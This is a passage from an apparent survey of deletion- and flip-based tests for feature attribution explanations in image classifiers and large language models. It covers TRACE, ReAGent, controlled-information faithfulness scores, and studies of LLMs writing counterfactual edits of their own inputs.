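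Image classifiers are also sensitive to damage that removes little evidence. *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (Nam and Lee, 2022) shows a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey, that the network VGG-16 classifies correctly. Erasing 4,000 pixels clustered on the face didn't change the classification, but erasing 4,000 random pixels changed it to "shower cap", so a flip test would rate the random pixels as more important than the face.

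That is a single photograph, but Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet. They deleted random patches of different sizes, and for the same total deleted area, the class probability fell faster when the patches were smaller and more scattered.

Wang and Wang's method, TRACE, exploits this sensitivity by searching directly for the removal order with the best masking score. A simple version deletes, at each step, the patch whose removal lowers the class probability most. The full version starts with a complete order, repeatedly swaps two patches, and keeps swaps that improve the score. It sometimes keeps a worse order too, to avoid getting stuck on one that no single swap can improve. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but with 16 patches TRACE came very close to a theoretical limit on the score.

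Wang and Wang then divided photographs into 49 patches and measured the total gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves. On ResNet-18 with a black filler, TRACE scored 31.7, while the best of eight attribution methods scored 16.2. TRACE also had the highest score on the other five networks and with two other fillers.

The order with the best score didn't always rank the patches sensibly. When the researchers optimised only for MoRF, TRACE found orders that made the class probability collapse quickly. But masking the patches in reverse, starting with the supposedly least important, also made it fall quickly. With small patches, the heat maps for these orders looked like noise. Optimising for LeRF worked better, because the top-ranked patches preserved the class when kept and lowered its probability when removed. Wang and Wang therefore recommend large patches, and either LeRF or the gap between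 the MoRF and LeRF curves rather than MoRF alone.

They see the optimised order as the best explanation by a deletion test's implicit standard, and question whether anyone wants that explanation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* argues more firmly that such orders depart from the purpose of an explanation, which is to reflect the model's behaviour. An optimised order still accurately describes how to lower a class score by masking. But one attribution method may beat another on a deletion test because masking according to its maps damages the image more, not because its maps identify the evidence better.

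### When either word is enough

The absence of a flip can also mislead. In the film review "dull plot but superb gripping acting", deleting only "superb" or only "gripping" doesn't flip the decision, although both words raise the classifier's score.

Deleting both words reveals that the pair matters, but not how the classifier uses it. Compare the usual classifier, which adds the weights of the two words, with one that counts only the larger weight:

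| Words removed | Score, adding both weights | Score, larger weight only | Decision in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 1.0 | positive |
| gripping | 1.0 | 1.0 | positive |
| superb | 0.5 | 0.5 | positive |
| superb, gripping | −1.5 | −1.5 | negative |

The two classifiers make the same decision for all 64 combinations of the review's six words, so no flip test based on deletion can tell them apart. We have to look at the scores to see that "gripping" adds 2.0 to the full review's score in one classifier and nothing in the other, where it is only a backup.

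Sufficient input subsets at least show that there are alternatives. After finding one sufficient set, the procedure of Carter and colleagues masks it and searches the remaining features for another. It stops when the remaining features no longer reach the threshold, so masking all the sets together always takes the score below it. With the threshold at a score of 0, the procedure finds "superb", then "gripping", and stops because the rest of the review scores −1.5. Together, the two words form a flip set. Carter and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every alternative if the model takes the maximum over separate groups of features and each group reaches the threshold, but only with all its members present.

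Redundancy also makes the finding about exceptions in code harder to interpret. The code that a test runs may contain the command that raises the exception, while the documentation describes the same behaviour in words. If TOGLL can use either, deleting the documentation will change little, even if the model normally uses both. Deleting each separately and both at once would help test this.

### Allowing any small change

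Most of these tests fix the replacement in advance. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, object that this favours features that differ most from the filler. If the filler is black, masking a black dog changes very little, so the dog will seem unimportant. They instead look for the smallest change of any kind that flips the decision. For a set S of features, they measure

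ε(S) = min ‖δ‖, where C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S.

If S contains the highlighted features, ε(S) should be small, because small changes to important features should be enough to flip the decision. If S contains all the other features, it should be large. (c-Eval, from an earlier section, measures only the latter.)

For the film review, we can again let word counts take any value, even a negative one. If only "dull" and "acting" can change, ε is 2.47, as in the c-Eval example. If only "superb" and "gripping" can change, it is

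ε = 3.0 / √(2.5² + 2.0²) = 0.94.

The measure also separates single words that a flip test treats alike. Deleting either "gripping" or "acting" leaves the verdict positive, but the measure is 1.5 for "gripping" and 15 for "acting". However, changing "gripping" by 1.5 would mean a count of minus one half, which is impossible in a real review. The measure therefore shows how sensitive the score is to a word, but does not show that an actual edit to that word would flip the verdict.

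This approach can also detect when the absence of something matters. In an image of a white "2" on a black background, the explanation of Hsieh and colleagues highlights some of the empty space, where extra strokes would turn the digit into a 0, 8 or 9. Masking that space with black would not reveal its importance, because the image would stay the same.

They build explanations by searching for sets of features that score well on the measure. To catch features that matter only in combination, they estimate how much each candidate contributes alongside random groups of other features.

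Calculating ε exactly is impractical for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with an adversarial attack. As with c-Eval, the estimate may be too high, and the attack may exploit patterns that never occur in ordinary images. A low value may mean that a region contains important evidence, or only that the network is easy to fool there. Removing the fixed filler avoids the bias against dark dogs but doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

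## What changes when the classifier is a large language model?

An ordinary classifier returns a score for each class in a fixed list, whereas a large language model returns text. To classify film reviews with a large language model, people write a prompt with an instruction, such as "answer only positive or negative", followed by the review. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks a token, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

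When the classifier is a large language model, its decision is a generated word or sentence, and its input contains both the text to be judged and the instructions for judging it. Most of these models were trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, so they may have no mask token that they treat as a gap. Many are available only through online services that hide the weights, which rules out explanations based on gradients or attention.

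"Critical tokens" can also mean tokens in a reasoning model's own output. Testing these involves changing the output partway through and letting the model continue, whereas a flip test changes the prompt.

### What counts as a flip

The simplest approach is to compare the probabilities of two words, the target (the model's original answer) and a foil (an alternative). The decision flips when the foil becomes more probable than the target.

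If the model's answer changes from "positive" to "good", a program that compares exact words will record a flip even though the verdict is the same. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the words that express each verdict.

Refusals are harder to handle. If a test masks most of a review, the model may reply that it can't judge the text. Suppose "positive" then has a probability of 0.002, "negative" 0.003, and the first word of a refusal 0.9. Comparing only "positive" and "negative" would record a flip to "negative", even though the model would almost never give that answer. But if refusals count as flips, any highlight whose removal makes the prompt unreadable will look critical. Reporting refusals separately is safer, as Conti and colleagues did with translations that contained neither of the two words under study.

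The instructions cause a similar problem. Deleting "negative" from "answer only positive or negative" could change the answer without removing any evidence about the film. A test of the evidence should therefore mask only the review. Even line breaks may change the answer, as they seemed to change the code model's decision.

A model that picks its words at random according to their probabilities can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers usually avoid this by making the model always choose the most probable word.

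### Rewriting the highlighted words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested attributions by replacing the highlighted words with fluent text. They trained small language models, called editors, to fill gaps in a text to fit a given label. They masked the top-ranked 10% of tokens and gave the editor the foil label. If the rewritten text didn't flip the classifier's decision, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. A better attribution should flip the decision with less masking.

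They explained the decisions of two versions of Gemma 2B, one fine-tuned for each task and one trained only to follow instructions in general. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the share of altered short film reviews that were out-of-distribution when they chose the tokens by deleting each in turn.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | General model |
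|---|---|---|
| Editor (Pythia 1.4B) | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Deletion | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Attention masking | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |

For the general model, only the editor's texts look ordinary. The low figures for the fine-tuned model don't prove that mask tokens are harmless, because training a model to output labels may make it less reliable for measuring how natural a text is. The replacement can also change the verdict on an explanation, as in the ICE experiments.

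On short reviews, rewriting the tokens with the largest gradients flipped 67.5% of the fine-tuned model's decisions, compared with 22.5% for random tokens. For the general model, the figures were 34.5% and 21.0%. On news stories, rewriting the tokens with the largest gradients flipped fewer of the general model's decisions than rewriting random ones, 12.0% compared with 20.5%. The random baseline is essential because the editor adds evidence for the foil wherever the gaps are. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may have learned the same shortcuts as the model it is testing.

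### Finding important words without the weights

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, describe an attribution method that needs the probabilities of a model's next words but not its weights. It works as follows:

1. Give every token in the prompt a random score.
2. Replace a random 30% of the tokens with words suggested by RoBERTa.
3. Measure how far the probability of the model's original next word falls.
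4. If it falls, raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others. If it rises, do the opposite.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the original word remains among the model's three most probable next words when the lowest-scoring tokens, by default 70% of them, are replaced.

If the probability falls by Δp, step 4 multiplies the scores of the replaced tokens by (1 + Δp)/(1 − Δp), divides the other scores by the same number, and rescales all the scores to add up to 1. For example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 multiplies the scores of the replaced tokens by four before rescaling. One round isn't enough to identify which of those tokens mattered, but over many random selections the important ones should end up with the highest scores. In one example, a traveller arrives in Tennessee and is later "staying in my favorite city", and the model continues the text with "Nashville". ReAGent gives high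 scores to "Tennessee" and "city".

Step 5 is a loose test of sufficiency. The original word only has to stay in the top three, so the test can pass even if the answer changes.

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, using soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency. They found that the probability of a single word often fell almost to zero after masking, which made it a poor measure. They therefore compared the probabilities of all possible next words before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

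H(P, Q) = √(½ · Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

This distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. It doesn't account for synonyms. If "film" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and "movie" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the distance is 0.63, although the meaning has hardly changed.

ReAGent had the best score in 17 of 18 comparisons of averages across tasks or models. Using RoBERTa's natural replacements instead of random words mainly saved time. The method needed an average of 108 to 364 rounds with RoBERTa's replacements, depending on the model, and more than 3,000 with random words. But random words gave better soft comprehensiveness on all six models.

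### Masking the same amount for every method

These results also depend on the size of each method's attributions, a known weakness of soft scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured the effect on long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. When the test kept tokens according to their attributions, it kept an average of 8 words for one method and 80 when the attributions were random numbers. The random attributions ranked second out of eight on soft sufficiency.

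Their remedy is to raise every attribution sᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens and π is the average share to keep. Suppose one method gives three words attributions of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, the squares of those numbers. The rankings are the same, but the uncontrolled test would keep an average of 1.5 words for the first method and 0.89 for the second. With π set to one half, α is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and both now keep 1.5 words with identical probabilities. For comprehensiveness, π is the share to remove instead. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

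The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 70B over three classification and two text generation tasks. Higher is better in both columns. Grad-ELLM is the researchers' own method, which combines gradients with information from the attention layers. Value zeroing blanks out one token at a time inside the model.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.420 | 0.593 |
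| Attention | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| Random | 0.377 | 0.510 |
| Input × gradient | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.370 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.366 | 0.601 |

Every method beat random numbers on sufficiency, but three did worse than random on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM also came first on comprehensiveness for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while no method dominated on sufficiency. Its lead is less impressive than it looks because Huang and Chan used the same scores to choose how many layers it uses for each model and data set. On one of the two smaller models, it would also drop to fourth if one set of yes-or-no questions were left out.

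Most methods beat random numbers only when π was above about one half. That is discouraging for anyone looking for a small set of critical tokens. The researchers aren't sure whether the models need a lot of context for these tasks or the methods rank the wrong words highest.

ReAGent did about as well as random numbers on controlled comprehensiveness and somewhat better on sufficiency. This is not a fair test, though, because Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 rounds to save computation.

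They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests that recorded flips instead of falls in probability. The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose masking one method's top words lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.55 on every text, while masking another's lowers it from 0.99 to 0.45 on half the texts and leaves the rest unchanged. With two classes, the first method has the larger average fall (0.44 compared with 0.27), but only the second flips any decisions, and it flips half of them.

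Huang and Chan say that value zeroing should in theory be unbeatable in tests that measure drops in probability, because it ranks tokens by their direct effect on the prediction. They expect a smaller advantage for flips, which depend on crossing the boundary between classes. Even for drops in probability, the argument holds only if tokens contribute independently, since value zeroing tests them one at a time. In the flip-based deletion test, value zeroing came first on Llama and attention on Mistral. Grad-ELLM did fairly well on deletion but beat only random numbers and ReAGent on insertion.

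### Asking the model to flip itself

A language model can also write its own counterfactual. The user asks for an answer, then asks the model to edit the input so that its answer would be different. The user then runs the edited input in a new conversation to check whether the answer changes. This needs no access to weights or probabilities, so it can be done with a closed model.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They specified the new answer and counted an edit as valid only if it produced that answer. The table shows the share of valid edits for the worst, median and best model on each task, and how much of the text those edits changed.

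| Task | Worst | Median | Best | Median change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 42% | 94% | 99% | 59% |
| Yes-or-no decisions about people | 33% | 84% | 90% | 30% |
| Financial tweets | 65% | 82% | 88% | 45% |
| Sentence pairs | 23% | 72% | 91% | 38% |
| Income above $50,000 | 0% | 53% | 100% | 12% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 4% | 13% | 5% |

(The 0% for income comes from Gemma 2 9B, which almost never produced a usable edit on that task.)

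The median model nearly always managed to flip a film review, but by rewriting more than half of it.

The mathematics results may reflect poor arithmetic more than poor self-knowledge. In one problem, a box starts with 2 pounds of sweets, and someone triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and doubles the total, which gives 16. Asked to change the answer to 25, Llama 3.1 70B raised the starting weight to 3 pounds. That makes the correct answer 22, but the model answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25. The edit would still count as a flip if any change of answer were enough.

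The new conversation matters because the models may otherwise simply repeat the requested number. When the original answer and the request for an edit stayed in the conversation, the share of valid mathematics edits rose from 6% to 85% for Gemma 2 27B and from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small.

### Does naming the words first help?

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also had the models name the parts of the input that led to their answer and then edit only those parts. This lowered the share of valid edits in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and task, although it should have raised the share if the models could identify their own critical words.

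Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). The table gives flip rates for six of them on film reviews and on sentence pairs, where the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Model | Reviews, direct edit | Reviews, words named first | Pairs, direct edit | Pairs, words named first |
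|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 3.5% | 22.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 93.5% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 11.6% | 52.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 92.0% |

Across all the tests, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found a similar but less clear pattern, with the larger model of a family doing better in 12 of 18 comparisons. Very small models may fail for reasons unrelated to explanation. For example, Llama 3.2 1B changed about half of each film review but flipped only 3% of its answers, which would happen if it gave nearly every review the same label.

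Naming the words first raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 cases and lowered it in nine, including all six involving the three largest Qwen models. It usually made the edits smaller and moved more of them to words that people had marked as evidence. For the largest Qwen models, the explanations therefore generally looked more plausible but changed the decision less often.

### How far from the smallest edit?

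Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edited text was to the original, but did not test whether a smaller edit would have worked. Free text has too many possible edits to check them all. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using inputs with only two to four features. In one task, the model was given a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and judged whether it costs more than $1.5 million. They ran the model on all 1,600 combinations, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each answer.

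They measured the size of a change with Gower's distance:

d = (1/n) · Σ |change in feature i| / (range of feature i),

where n is the number of features. Bedrooms range from 1 to 5, so adding one bedroom is a change of ¼ in one of four features, or 0.0625 overall. An edit's excess distance is its size minus that of the smallest edit that would have worked.

The researchers first asked for any edit that would change the answer, then separately for the smallest one, and explained the distance formula in the prompt. The table gives the results for house prices. Excess distance is calculated only for edits that changed the answer.

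| Model | Any edit: worked | Excess distance | Smallest edit: worked | Excess distance | Exactly the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 | 11% |
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 | 24% |

When the models weren't asked for a small edit, they changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases. That edit works, but it shows almost nothing about where the model's decision changes. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little to flip the answer. The other two tasks, on income and heart disease, showed the same trade-off. Across all seven models and three tasks, the models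 found a smallest working edit in an average of 15% of cases when asked for one, and never in more than 32%.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out unstable answers as an explanation, because 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income task also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also ruled out the possibility that the reasoning models couldn't use the distance formula. In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four houses every time.

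The models do not seem to try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared the sizes of possible edits but never considered whether they would change its own answer. It often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Instructing it to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%.

All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. A program can also run each edit and return the result to the model for another attempt, as in iFlip, so a user doesn't have to rely on the model's prediction of its own behaviour. Once an edit works, the program can undo the edit's changes one at a time until it is 1-minimal.
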